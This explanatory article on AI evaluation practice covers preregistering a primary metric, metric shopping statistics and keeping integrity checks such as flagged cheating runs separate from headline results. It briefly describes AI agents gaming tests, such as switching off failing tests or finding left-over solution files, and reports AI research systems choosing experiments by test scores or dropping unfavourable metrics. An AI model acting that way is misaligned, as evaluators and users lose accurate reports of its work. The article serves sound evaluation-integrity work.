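# Naming the primary metric of an AI evaluation in advance, and keeping integrity checks out of that role

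## How an AI evaluation produces many numbers and one conclusion

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, score its work and condense the scores into a figure that supports a claim, such as that one system beats another or that a system is good enough for a certain job. Businesses use such claims to choose models. Lawmakers have started to rely on them too, and the European Union's AI Act refers to evaluations in several key provisions, as Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations.

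A single batch of evaluation runs gives a success rate, a cost, a running time, a count of suspicious runs and more, and different measures can put different systems first. Whoever writes up the results can look through them all and lead with the most flattering. A two-part rule prevents this. First, the evaluator names one primary metric before any results exist and bases the main claim on it. Second, the primary metric may never be a measure of whether the evaluation itself is trustworthy, such as the share of runs that a reviewer marked as cheating.

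### From task to comparison

The basic unit of an AI evaluation is the task, a single problem with fixed inputs and a stated test of success. In one example task from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a coding agent must close a security hole involving an empty password field. An agent is an AI system that works through a job in many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each attempt at a task is called a run, or trial. Evaluators often run each task more than once because models do not produce the same output every time.

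The model always works on the task through a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and limits. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a change in either can affect the score. Evaluation software also logs each run, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results.

A scorer then decides whether the run succeeded. The scorer may be a program, a second AI model with written grading instructions, or a person. For the password task, a program can run tests on the repaired code. The agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

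The evaluator then calculates a summary figure using a formula called a metric. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish the metric from the criterion, which is the quality the evaluator cares about. For example, the percentage of questions answered correctly is one metric for the criterion of correctness. They warn that evaluators who confuse the two may lose the ability to ask whether the metric suits the goal. Finally, the evaluator compares the result with that of a rival system, an older version or humans.

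Every step of an AI evaluation involves choices. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body with ten government members, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures for selecting items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its output. Few of these choices have a standard answer yet. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance.

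### One batch of runs, many figures

Even with all those choices fixed, an evaluation can produce several figures. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (written pass@3) and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). With ten attempts, the two figures are practically 100% and about 6%. Anthropic recommends the first kind of measure for tools where one success is enough and the second for agents whose users need consistency. That advice is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the agent is for, which can't be determined from the runs alone.

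NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is success on the questions in a test set, from generalized accuracy, which is an estimate of success on the wider population of similar questions.

Results also depend on the scorer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic scorers to the same 2,160 runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an agent serves simulated customers. The scorers had access to different information and their errors were consistently biased in different directions, so they were not interchangeable measures of success. Other researchers deliberately measure many things. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of agent reliability that covered 14 models, more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve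 metrics.

The figures from an evaluation don't always favour the same candidate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), reports a comparison of training methods in which the winner depended on the measure. A method called COMBO won on validation accuracy at a matched training step, but only because that comparison stopped at step 40 of a 100-step budget. Another, GSPO, won by about 67% on the highest reward within the budget, and also won on entropy, roughly the variety left in the model's choices. The guide treats these results as answers to different questions, which seems right, but a reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that another measure favoured the other method. This single comparison shows that the winner can change, but not how often that happens.

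### Two invented agents

In a hypothetical evaluation, agents A and B each attempt the same 1,000 tasks once. A has 600 clean passes, 50 flagged passes and 350 failures. B has 520 clean passes, 200 flagged passes and 280 failures.

A flagged run is an attempt that a reviewer or detector has marked as cheating or otherwise invalid. A flagged pass is a flagged run that the scorer counted as a success. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives examples of how this happens: a model searches for the benchmark's answers online, switches off a test that its code fails, or finds a solution file left in the test environment.

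The evaluator also records what each task cost and what share of the agent's steps the log captured in full.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 600 | 520 | A |
| Flagged passes (fewer is better) | 50 | 200 | A |
| Failures (fewer is better) | 350 | 280 | B |
| Cost per task | $4.00 | $3.10 | B |
| Steps fully logged | 91% | 99% | B |

Someone selling B could truthfully report that it fails less often, costs less and leaves a fuller record, while someone selling A could truthfully report that it has more clean passes and far fewer suspicious ones. Choosing the headline metric after seeing the results is metric shopping, and it raises the chance of a false conclusion even when every reported number is correct. The conclusion also depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts the 250 flagged passes as successes, counts them as failures or leaves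 them out.

### The role of a metric, and what it measures

The vocabulary for sorting these measures runs along two lines. One is the role that a metric plays in the argument.

The **primary metric** is the one measure named before anyone sees results and used to judge the evaluation's main claim. If the claim is that A solves more tasks of this kind than B, the natural choice is the share of tasks solved, with a stated rule for handling flagged passes.

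A **secondary metric** is also named in advance, but it adds to the main result and cannot replace it, even if the main result is disappointing. Cost per task would be a suitable one here. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for researchers in engineering and computer science, suggests including cost or overhead among the secondary metrics and reporting them whether or not they favor the new method. Its example is a method that improves the primary metric by 3% but increases overhead tenfold or more. Krishnamachari does not consider this a clear win and thinks readers should be able to see why.

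An **exploratory metric** is one that someone examines without having committed to it in advance. Suppose that after evaluating A and B, the evaluator sorts the logged failures by task length and finds that B's failures are concentrated in the longest tasks. That may be a real weakness, or just the kind of pattern that appears whenever someone sorts 280 failures in enough ways. The observation can suggest a claim, but the evaluator needs a new evaluation to confirm it.

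Published benchmarks already use these labels, though sometimes less strictly. *SmartSalesBench* (2026), a test of AI sales agents, sorts nine metrics into primary, secondary and exploratory tiers, and bases all its comparisons between experiments on the three primary metrics. The tiers show which metrics matter most. But if each of two agents leads on some of the primary metrics, the tiers don't determine which agent did better overall, so the author still has to choose.

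Metrics also differ in what they measure. An **outcome metric** measures the thing the claim is about, such as the share of tasks solved. An **integrity-oriented metric** measures whether the evaluation can be trusted. The table includes two of these, the flagged passes and the share of steps fully logged. For B, 99% of steps were fully logged, so a reviewer can retrace nearly everything B did, including its failures.

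Several recent designs keep the two apart. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) proposes a sequence for agents that do financial research:

1. Check each record's inputs, for example that the task, the agent's run and the grading criteria belong together.
2. Check the reference information and the evidence.
3. Assess the quality of the outcome and of the execution.
4. Check the grading itself before accepting the result.

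A record counts as valid only if it meets all four integrity requirements (input, reference, evidence and grading). These requirements determine whether to use the record, and performance is scored separately.

*One-Eval* (2026), an AI system that sets up evaluations automatically, prompts a model to label each metric it recommends as primary, secondary or diagnostic. In the example its instructions give for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the primary metric is whether the evaluated model's answer numerically matches the correct one. The extraction rate, which is the share of responses from which the software could extract an answer, is diagnostic. A low extraction rate means that the accuracy figure may reflect a formatting fault, but every answer could be wrong even when the rate is 100%.

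Whether a metric is an outcome or an integrity check depends on the claim being tested. The share of runs flagged for cheating is an integrity check in an evaluation of coding skill, but it is the outcome in a study of how often agents cheat.

### Writing the choice down

If an evaluator picks a metric in advance but doesn't record the choice, outsiders can't check it. **Preregistration** means recording the question, the metrics and the analysis in a dated, unalterable form before the results exist. To compare A and B, the evaluator might deposit a two-page plan in a public repository on Monday, stating the claim, the 1,000 tasks, the primary metric and the method of comparison, and start the first run on Tuesday. Readers can then compare the final write-up with the plan.

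Carro and colleagues build their six-phase protocol around preregistration, which closes the third phase, after the evaluator has set the goals, designed the evaluation and drawn up the project plan. The evaluator can keep the plan private, share it with selected reviewers or make it public. The evaluator may deviate from the registered plan but must explain any deviations in a final report at the end of the sixth phase. Carro and colleagues want these safeguards because commercial developers have a strong incentive to show their systems in a good light, and can do so by reporting only favourable benchmarks, drawing only favourable comparisons or picking the most flattering metric.

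Not everyone means the same thing by "preregistration". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for AI evaluations, but describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluators start setting up the model for testing, which is closer to internal sign-off than to a public deposit. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, asks for a much more detailed registration that fixes the task, model, tools, budgets, baseline, rules for what counts as valid, stopping point and statistical analysis before the audited run begins.

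### Where the two halves of the rule come from

The practice of naming a primary metric in advance comes from clinical trials, where metrics are called variables or endpoints. The European Medicines Agency's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), its edition of an international guideline, says that a trial should generally have only one primary variable. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, a drug that shows no effect on its primary endpoints does not win approval, while secondary endpoints can support the primary result or show additional effects. Exploratory endpoints, in the FDA's summary of its guidance, generally do not support definitive conclusions. The advice for computing research is similar. Krishnamachari tells authors to pick one primary metric tied to the main claim before the experiment and keep to it. *What Broke & Why* adds that they should fix the budget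 at the same time, because in its example the stopping point helped determine the winner.

The second half of the rule has less precedent. The investment-research framework and *One-Eval* both separate checks on the evaluation from measures of performance, but the rule goes further by forbidding a check from becoming the headline result. For A and B, this means that gaps in a log or many flagged passes may lead the evaluator to investigate, repeat runs or withhold a conclusion. The evaluator cannot, however, conclude from B's 99% to 91% lead in logging that B is better at solving tasks.

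## Metric shopping and the false conclusions it produces

Metric shopping, or choosing the headline metric after seeing the results, can let the same candidate win whatever the results are. An evaluator comparing the two invented agents may notice that B is cheaper and report a win for B on cost. If B had been more expensive but had more clean passes, the same evaluator might have led with clean passes instead. Readers who see only the headline cannot tell that B would have won either way.

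Researchers count metric shopping among the "questionable research practices", a term from psychology for habits that inflate results but fall short of fraud. Machine learning has many others, including letting test questions leak into training data, tuning one's own system but not the systems it is compared with, and reporting the best of several runs as if it were the only one.

### Practices that resemble it

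Outcome switching, a known problem in medical trials, means replacing the outcome named in a trial's plan with a more favourable one. Metric shopping does not require a plan, since an evaluator who never named a metric can still choose the most favourable one after seeing the results.

Naming a primary metric in advance does not prevent a developer from inflating a score by choosing among prompts or model variants. If B's developer tries twelve prompts and enters the one that gave the most clean passes, B's score is inflated even though everyone agreed on clean passes from the start. To prevent this, the evaluator also has to fix the prompt and the model version in advance.

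Inventing the hypothesis after seeing the results changes the claim. An evaluator who notices that B's failures cluster in the longest tasks may write as though the evaluation had set out to test B on long tasks. This often accompanies metric shopping, since an evaluator who puts cost in the headline needs a claim about cost.

Optimising a system for a metric happens before the evaluation and changes the system itself. A developer who trains B on tasks like those in the benchmark raises B's score, though B may do no better on other work. Announcing the metric early can make this worse, because developers have more time to optimise for it.

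### Why it needs no dishonesty

An evaluator can fall into metric shopping without trying and discarding any metrics. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who performs only one analysis can still have a multiple comparisons problem, meaning a higher risk of false findings because there were many comparisons to choose from. The problem depends on how many comparisons the researcher might have made if the data had looked different. FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* adds that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. "B is the better agent" could mean more clean passes, fewer failures or a lower bill.

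Gelman gives an example in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018). A researcher notices a striking pattern among men but not women, tests it among men, and later tells a critic that there was only ever one comparison. Gelman's answer is that the problem remains as long as the data affected the choice of comparison. He sees little difference here between choices about analysis and choices about preparing the data. With A and B, the decision on flagged passes is of the second sort, and it reverses the result: B leads by 720 to 650 if they count as successes, and A leads by 600 to 520 if they count as failures. An evaluator who settles that point after seeing the totals can have perfectly good reasons for either answer. (Gelman's own preferred remedy, incidentally, is not a single preregistered comparison.)

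So asking evaluators how many metrics they tried isn't much use. An honest evaluator may correctly answer "one", but the calculation should use the number of metrics they would have been willing to present as the main result.

### The chance of a false winner

Suppose agents A and B are equally good on every metric. Their scores will still differ a little, because each gets lucky on some tasks and unlucky on others. A significance test checks whether a difference is larger than such luck would usually produce. The evaluator sets the test's error rate, α, usually to 0.05. The test then reports a difference, called a false positive, in 5% of the cases where none exists.

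With a single metric, the chance of avoiding a false positive is 1 − α, or 95%. With k independent metrics, the chance of avoiding one on every metric is (1 − α) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − α)^k

If two agents are identical and each of ten independent metrics is tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty metrics the chance is about 64%, so an evaluator who is free to headline any of them will more often than not be able to report a false winner.

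Those figures include false positives in favour of either agent. Someone selling B can use only the half that favour B, so their chance of finding at least one is about 22% with ten metrics and 40% with twenty. Both are still well above the 2.5% chance with a single metric.

Metrics from the same runs are rarely independent, though. An agent that solves more tasks also tends to fail fewer, so a lucky batch of runs improves both counts. This correlation lowers the chance of a false winner. The right-hand column below is based on the assumptions that the differences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.5.

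| Metrics to choose from | Chance of a false positive, independent metrics | Chance of a false positive, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% |

At a correlation of 0.9, ten metrics still give about a 13% chance of a false positive. The chance returns to 5% only when the correlation is perfect and the ten metrics are effectively one. Three versions of accuracy therefore give an evaluator less room to shop than accuracy, cost and speed do. This is slightly awkward, because measuring several different things is otherwise good practice.

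Evaluators can correct for the number of tests by requiring stronger evidence from each. But readers can't apply this correction to results from an evaluator who shopped for a metric, because they don't know how many tests were run.

### How much selection exaggerates a lead

Choosing the metric with the most favourable result also makes the difference look bigger than it is. If there is no real difference between A and B, the measured difference on any one metric averages zero over many repetitions of the evaluation. But with ten independent, equally noisy metrics, the one most favourable to B will on average show B ahead by 1.54 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate.

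To convert this to percentage points, take two pass rates near 50%, each measured on 1,000 tasks. Each rate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.00025. If the two are independent, their difference has twice that variance, 0.0005, and a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The best of ten such comparisons therefore shows an average lead of about 3.4 points even when there is no real difference, and the best of twenty shows about 4.2 points.

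These averages cover all evaluations, including those where nothing reached significance. Chance differences that pass the 5% test are larger, averaging about 2.3 standard errors. Here that means a lead of roughly 5 points, which is larger than the leads behind many announcements.

Running more tasks reduces this exaggeration. With 4,000 tasks instead of 1,000, the standard error halves and the 3.4 points become 1.7. Metric shopping still produces false positives just as often, because the evaluator sets α and the test adjusts to the sample size. Selection also exaggerates real differences. If B really is better, the metric that happened to favor B most will usually overstate B's advantage.

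### A benchmark where the metric changes the winner

This argument assumes that real metrics disagree enough to make shopping among them worthwhile. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where they do, using JF-ICR, a benchmark of 253 exchanges between Japanese companies and their investors. A model reads the question and the company's reply, then rates the reply on a five-step scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. The researchers ran four models with five versions of the instructions and three randomness settings, and scored the answers with five metrics.

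Under the standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on exact accuracy, with 61.7% of its labels correct, followed by GPT-5.4 (56.1%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (55.3%) and Qwen3 (54.2%). The ranking was different for worst-class accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the label it handles worst. Chang and colleagues combined the results from all the settings in three ways, and Gemini came first on this metric each time, while Claude came second, third or fourth.

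The reason is that only two of the 253 replies are strong refusals, so a single label can change a model's score on this metric by 50 percentage points. Another of the five metrics had the opposite weakness. It gives credit for near misses, so a program that answered "weak commitment" every time would score 91%.

Chang and colleagues recognized that readers might suspect them of dropping troublesome metrics, so they fixed a screening rule before ranking the models. To qualify, a metric had to leave at least 15% of its scale above the score of that one-answer program, rest on at least 50 examples, and show differences between models at least as large as its sampling noise. Worst-class accuracy and the near-miss metric failed. The other three qualified, and when only those were used, the three ways of combining results ranked all four models in the same order. Chang and colleagues say that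 lowering the 15% minimum to 5% would have let the near-miss metric back in and changed their conclusions about that agreement.

Even on exact accuracy, none of the six pairwise differences between models under the standard instructions, including Claude's 7.5-point lead over Qwen, stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A marketer for Gemini could truthfully have claimed first place based on two examples, while Claude's more defensible first place rested on gaps that 253 items were too few to confirm. The study shows how much room there was for metric shopping, but it has no evidence on whether anyone did it.

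### Selection by automated researchers

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether AI systems that do research take such an opportunity. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two "AI scientist" systems that carry a research task from the idea through the experiments to a finished paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data.

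The task came with two equally defensible metrics. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. The researchers corrupted some of the test labels so that one metric or the other came out lower, depending on the version. With a simple baseline method, the gap between the metrics was about 3 points in one version and 5 in the other, so leaving out the worse figure would make the results look better.

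The study found no evidence that either system picked the flattering metric. Agent Laboratory mostly chose its metric by the order of the instructions. When the shape metric came first in the prompt, the system reported that metric alone in all 20 runs, whether its score was the higher or the lower one. The logs show that the system made this arbitrary choice while planning, before it had any results, so it was not metric shopping.

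In one less reassuring setting, where the colour metric came first in the prompt and came out lower, Agent Laboratory left it out in 3 of 10 runs. It never left the colour metric out when that metric came out higher. Ten runs per setting are too few to distinguish this difference from chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the metrics it was given in 30% to 60% of its runs, depending on the setting, and instead used others it chose itself.

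Both systems did select on results at a later stage, when deciding which experiment to write up. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Validation data are for choosing between versions during development, while test data are supposed to stay unseen until the end. They then inverted only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices.

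In 200 trials per condition, The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the candidate that did worst in training to choosing it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%. Both were choosing among candidates on a fixed metric, but the same arithmetic applies to choosing among metrics. If five candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best test score among them will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high. The 49% is not an error rate for ordinary use, since real experiments seldom do worst in training and best on the test.

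Little of this was visible in the finished papers. Luo and colleagues asked another AI model to judge whether a project contained a given fault, using a collection in which half the projects did. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. For metric misuse, accuracy rose from 49% to 73.5%. The researchers had to plant some of the faults themselves, including metric misuse, because the systems rarely or never produced them unprompted.

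### How much selection a leaderboard lead can survive

Human developers choose among candidates too. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite earlier work which found that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release, and released the best. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested, so Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried privately before a published lead stopped being convincing.

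Their formula has the same form as the one for metrics. They split each variant's score into a part shared by all the variants and a part specific to that variant. Given the shared part, the chance that all k variants stay below a certain lead is the chance that one variant does, raised to the power k. They then average this over the possible values of the shared part. Trying many variants gains less the more alike they are. In their illustrations, 27 related variants increase the lead needed to be convincing as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

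Anyone who argues that their metrics are too closely related for shopping to matter needs the correlation between the summary figures, which is easy to get wrong. The same difficulty arises when comparing models. In one family of related models, correctness on individual questions had a correlation of 0.90, but average scores over two benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.46. A mathematics benchmark with 1,319 questions supplied 91% of the random variation in the average, though it was far smaller than the other benchmark. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark as the random unit, instead of single questions, the correlation between average scores rose to 0.92.

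Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead had no statistical support even assuming no selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, whereas the largest lead in ten comparisons with no real difference averages 1.54. Assuming 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, none of the remaining three leads passed the main test. The test was inconclusive for one of them, and a cruder correction still supported that lead. The top-ranked model's lead would still have had support with up to about 17 hidden variants at that correlation.

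The figure 27 comes from a different platform, and the audit cannot show that any developer on this leaderboard privately tested variants. It does show that most gaps between neighbouring entries are too small to be meaningful, with or without selection, so hidden selection matters only for the few leads that look solid.

### A search for signs of gaming

If developers widely optimised for benchmarks, or reported only the ones that suited them, their models should look better on the benchmarks they report than on those they don't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested for this difference and found no statistically significant sign of it. Google DeepMind, one of these developers, funded the work.

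The test relies on a statistical model that puts benchmarks and AI models on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. Ho and colleagues split benchmarks created in 2024 or later into nine that at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported and ten that none had. They estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. At their estimated rates of progress, 0.55 units a year overall and 0.69 since April 2024, this difference equals about two to three months of progress.

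To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the benchmarks into random groups and measured the gap each time. Random groups produced a gap at least as large in 10% to 37% of cases, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, with an average of 22%. A gap of 0.12 could therefore plausibly be due to chance.

But the test could have missed a sizeable gap. If the random gaps follow a normal distribution around zero, the average of 22% implies that a gap had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap had to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months. The ranges cover one-sided and two-sided versions of the test, and the figures are rough because they are based on an average of many results. The ten best models in the data lie within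 about 0.2 units of one another, so gaming that reordered all of them could have gone undetected.

This test would also miss some kinds of gaming. The statistical model estimates benchmark difficulty and capabilities from the same scores, so if every developer had gained equally on the reported benchmarks, those benchmarks would mostly just appear easier. The data also include only one fixed metric per benchmark, so the test would not detect a developer switching metrics within a benchmark.

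## What must be fixed when a primary metric is named

Accuracy, the share of answers counted as correct, is too incomplete a specification to be a primary metric on its own. An evaluator who has promised only to report accuracy can still choose the questions, harness, scoring and comparison system after seeing how each choice affects the result.

The harness alone can change a score substantially. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with a standard harness that its rivals also use, and 95% with a harness that uses its developer's own features for managing the model's context (the text available to it as it works).

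The 60% is the right figure for comparing the model with a rival, while the 95% is a fair measure of how well it does with its developer's own features. An evaluator who had registered only "score on this benchmark" could publish either number, 35 points apart, without breaking the promise.

### Rankings that move while the models stay the same

The answer key can matter too. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) froze the outputs of several systems and changed only the scoring. In their main example, a system lists the relationships it finds between the people, places and organisations in a document. Researchers score relationships that appear within a single sentence separately from those that appear only across several, and often present a small gap between the two scores as a strength.

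On the same 498 documents, one system's gap was 3.1 points wider than the other's under the original answer key. The confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.7 to 4.6 points. Lu and colleagues then rescored the same outputs with a later answer key, which its makers had published to add relationships the original had missed. The difference became −0.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.9, so neither system clearly had the wider gap.

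This is only suggestive evidence about the two published systems, because Lu and colleagues used versions that they had retrained themselves, and they class the result as exploratory. Across their whole set of comparisons they counted 13 reversals. Ten came from changing the threshold for how confident a system had to be before its answer counted, three from changing the answer key, and none from changing the scoring formula. An evaluator who had fixed only the formula would have left open every choice that changed the order. (On the benchmark of Japanese companies' replies to investors, the formula did change the winner, so it needs fixing as well.)

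Lu and colleagues recommend stating the scoring function, answer key version, threshold, output format and prompt language before comparing models. An evaluation of agents needs to specify more details than these.

### What the plan has to settle

The plan must specify the task set, its version and the number of tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this number in advance for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts from one that does so for 0.5% of them. The probability that n prompts produce no harmful answer is 0.99^n for the worse model and 0.995^n for the better one.

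The ratio between these probabilities falls as n grows. After 138 clean answers, the odds that the evaluator has the worse model have halved, and after 458 they have fallen to a tenth. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, halving the odds takes nearly 1,400 prompts. No failures on a 520-prompt test is therefore good evidence at the original rates but weak evidence at these lower ones, and the evaluator can calculate this before running the test.

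The plan also has to state the unit of analysis, which is what the evaluator counts as one independent observation. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four preregistered studies of whether changing the harness improves language models. One test set had 3,942 questions about ageing and survival, drawn from only 789 separate groups of study participants. Questions about the same person provide overlapping evidence, so Xu and Chen based their confidence intervals on the groups. Treating every question as independent would probably have made the results look more certain than they were.

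The harness's limits need to be named along with the harness. Xu and Chen gave the model Qwen3-14B the same questions under several settings. When it could reason before answering but had to stop after 512 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), it hit the limit almost every time, and the scorer found an answer in only about 0.1% of its responses. With reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,500 tokens, it got 20.3% right. With 512 tokens for reasoning and up to 1,500 more for the answer, it got 40.4% right.

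The plan should state the model's exact version for the same reason, and software can enforce it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used a program that compared the model identifier returned with every response to the registered one and stopped if they differed.

The scorer needs a version number, a rule for missing or unreadable answers, and a rule for cheating. When Xu and Chen reran the analysis of their second study with a stricter way of reading answers, one of 13 verdicts changed from success to failure. Kaur similarly points out that a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers will produce a higher harm rate for an unchanged model.

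The plan also needs to state the number of attempts and how their results are combined, since an agent scores far higher if one success in three attempts is enough than if all three must succeed.

Even a named summary statistic can be ambiguous. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, edited an AI model's written self-description, gave the model memories, restored the original description and measured how much of the change in its answers remained. The measure was a ratio of two distances between answers, with 30 ratios for each model. For one model and one type of distance, the average of the 30 ratios was 0.784, while dividing one average distance by the other gives 0.760. Both are reasonable summaries, so the plan needs to state the formula.

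The baseline must be fixed along with the metric, because an evaluator who picks it afterwards can make the same score look like a large gain or no gain. Xu and Chen used an automatic search to find better prompts for Qwen3-14B, and it raised the model's score by 34 points over the setting without reasoning. But the two improved versions scored 54.0% and 54.5%, an undetectable gain over the 53.9% that the model would have scored by always giving the best fixed answer without reading the question.

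The rule for excluding runs or tasks must be specific enough that nobody has to interpret it later. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how reliably a model keeps a simple ledger over 400 steps. Each step included a random string to copy, and any run in which the model copied it correctly less than 90% of the time over 20 steps was excluded. None of the 212 runs in the original study met that condition for exclusion. A vaguer rule could have changed the result of the comparison between agents A and B. If the evaluator removed 80 of the 1,000 tasks as "unsuitable", and A had passed all 80 while B had failed them all, the agents would tie at 520 clean passes each.

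Finally, the plan needs the smallest difference that matters and a decision rule. Xu and Chen set the difference at 5 percentage points when they tested whether a simple setting, with reasoning switched off, was not meaningfully worse than more elaborate ones. The claim held if the whole confidence interval for the deficit was below 5 points and failed if the whole interval was above 5. Any other result was inconclusive. For one model on school mathematics problems, the simple setting scored 8.9 points lower, with an interval from 5.3 to 12.9, so the claim failed. An interval from 4 to 13 would have been inconclusive, even with nearly the same estimate.

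### A full specification for A and B

The evaluator of agents A and B could register the following plan. The version numbers, like the agents, are invented.

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | A solves a larger share of these tasks than B |
| Task set | All 1,000 tasks in version 2.1 of the test set |
| Unit of analysis | The task; each task gives one result for A and one for B |
| Models and harness | Exact model identifiers; harness release 4.2; the same prompt and tools for both; limits of 60 minutes and $10 per run |
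| Scorer | Test program release 1.3; a run passes if every test passes; missing output and flagged passes count as failures |
| Attempts | One per agent per task; one rerun if the harness crashes before the agent's first action |
| Summary statistic | Clean passes divided by tasks, as a percentage |
| Comparison | A's percentage minus B's, paired by task, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Smallest difference that matters | 3 percentage points |
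| Exclusions | Any task whose test program rejects the reference solution, removed for both agents before the first run |
| Decision rule | A is better if the whole interval is above +3; B is better if it is all below −3; the agents are practically equal if it all lies between −3 and +3; otherwise the result is inconclusive |

The required lead of 3 points should come from what the evaluation is for. A costs $0.90 more per task than B, or $900 more over 1,000 tasks. A 3-point lead over those tasks is 30 extra clean passes, so each one costs $30. For a business that values a solved task at about $30, a smaller lead would not justify the extra cost.

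A's 600 clean passes and B's 520 give a difference of 8 points. If the two agents' results were independent, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the confidence interval would run from 3.7 to 12.3. The whole interval is above 3, so A is better under the plan. In practice both agents tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, which makes a paired comparison more precise. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from 4.9 to 11.1.

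If the evaluator had registered 5 points as the smallest difference that matters, the result would be inconclusive with either interval. After seeing a lower limit of 3.7, someone who wanted A to win could easily argue that 3 points had always been the sensible choice.

The evaluator can also check in advance whether 1,000 tasks are enough. With pass rates near 50%, A would need a true lead of about 9.3 points for an 80% chance of a verdict in its favour if the results are independent, or about 7.4 points if their correlation is 0.5. If a 6-point lead is worth detecting, the evaluator should find more tasks before registering the plan.

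### Showing that the plan came first

A specification prevents metric shopping only if it existed before the results, and readers need a way to check this. The simplest way is to deposit the plan in a registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date and keeps a copy. Xu and Chen did so for their fourth study and made the registration public when they published the results. Keeping the registration private until then lets an evaluator commit to a plan without revealing the test to developers who might train on it.

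Software teams often use git instead, which saves successive versions of files as dated commits. Many teams add a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so anyone with the original hash can tell whether the text has changed.

Zhang combines these methods. Each plan has a hash in the file's header, and a git tag marks the version. Whenever someone tries to save a change, an automatic check recalculates the hash and blocks the change if the result doesn't match the header. If a plan turns out to have a flaw, Zhang creates a new version with its own hash and keeps the old version.

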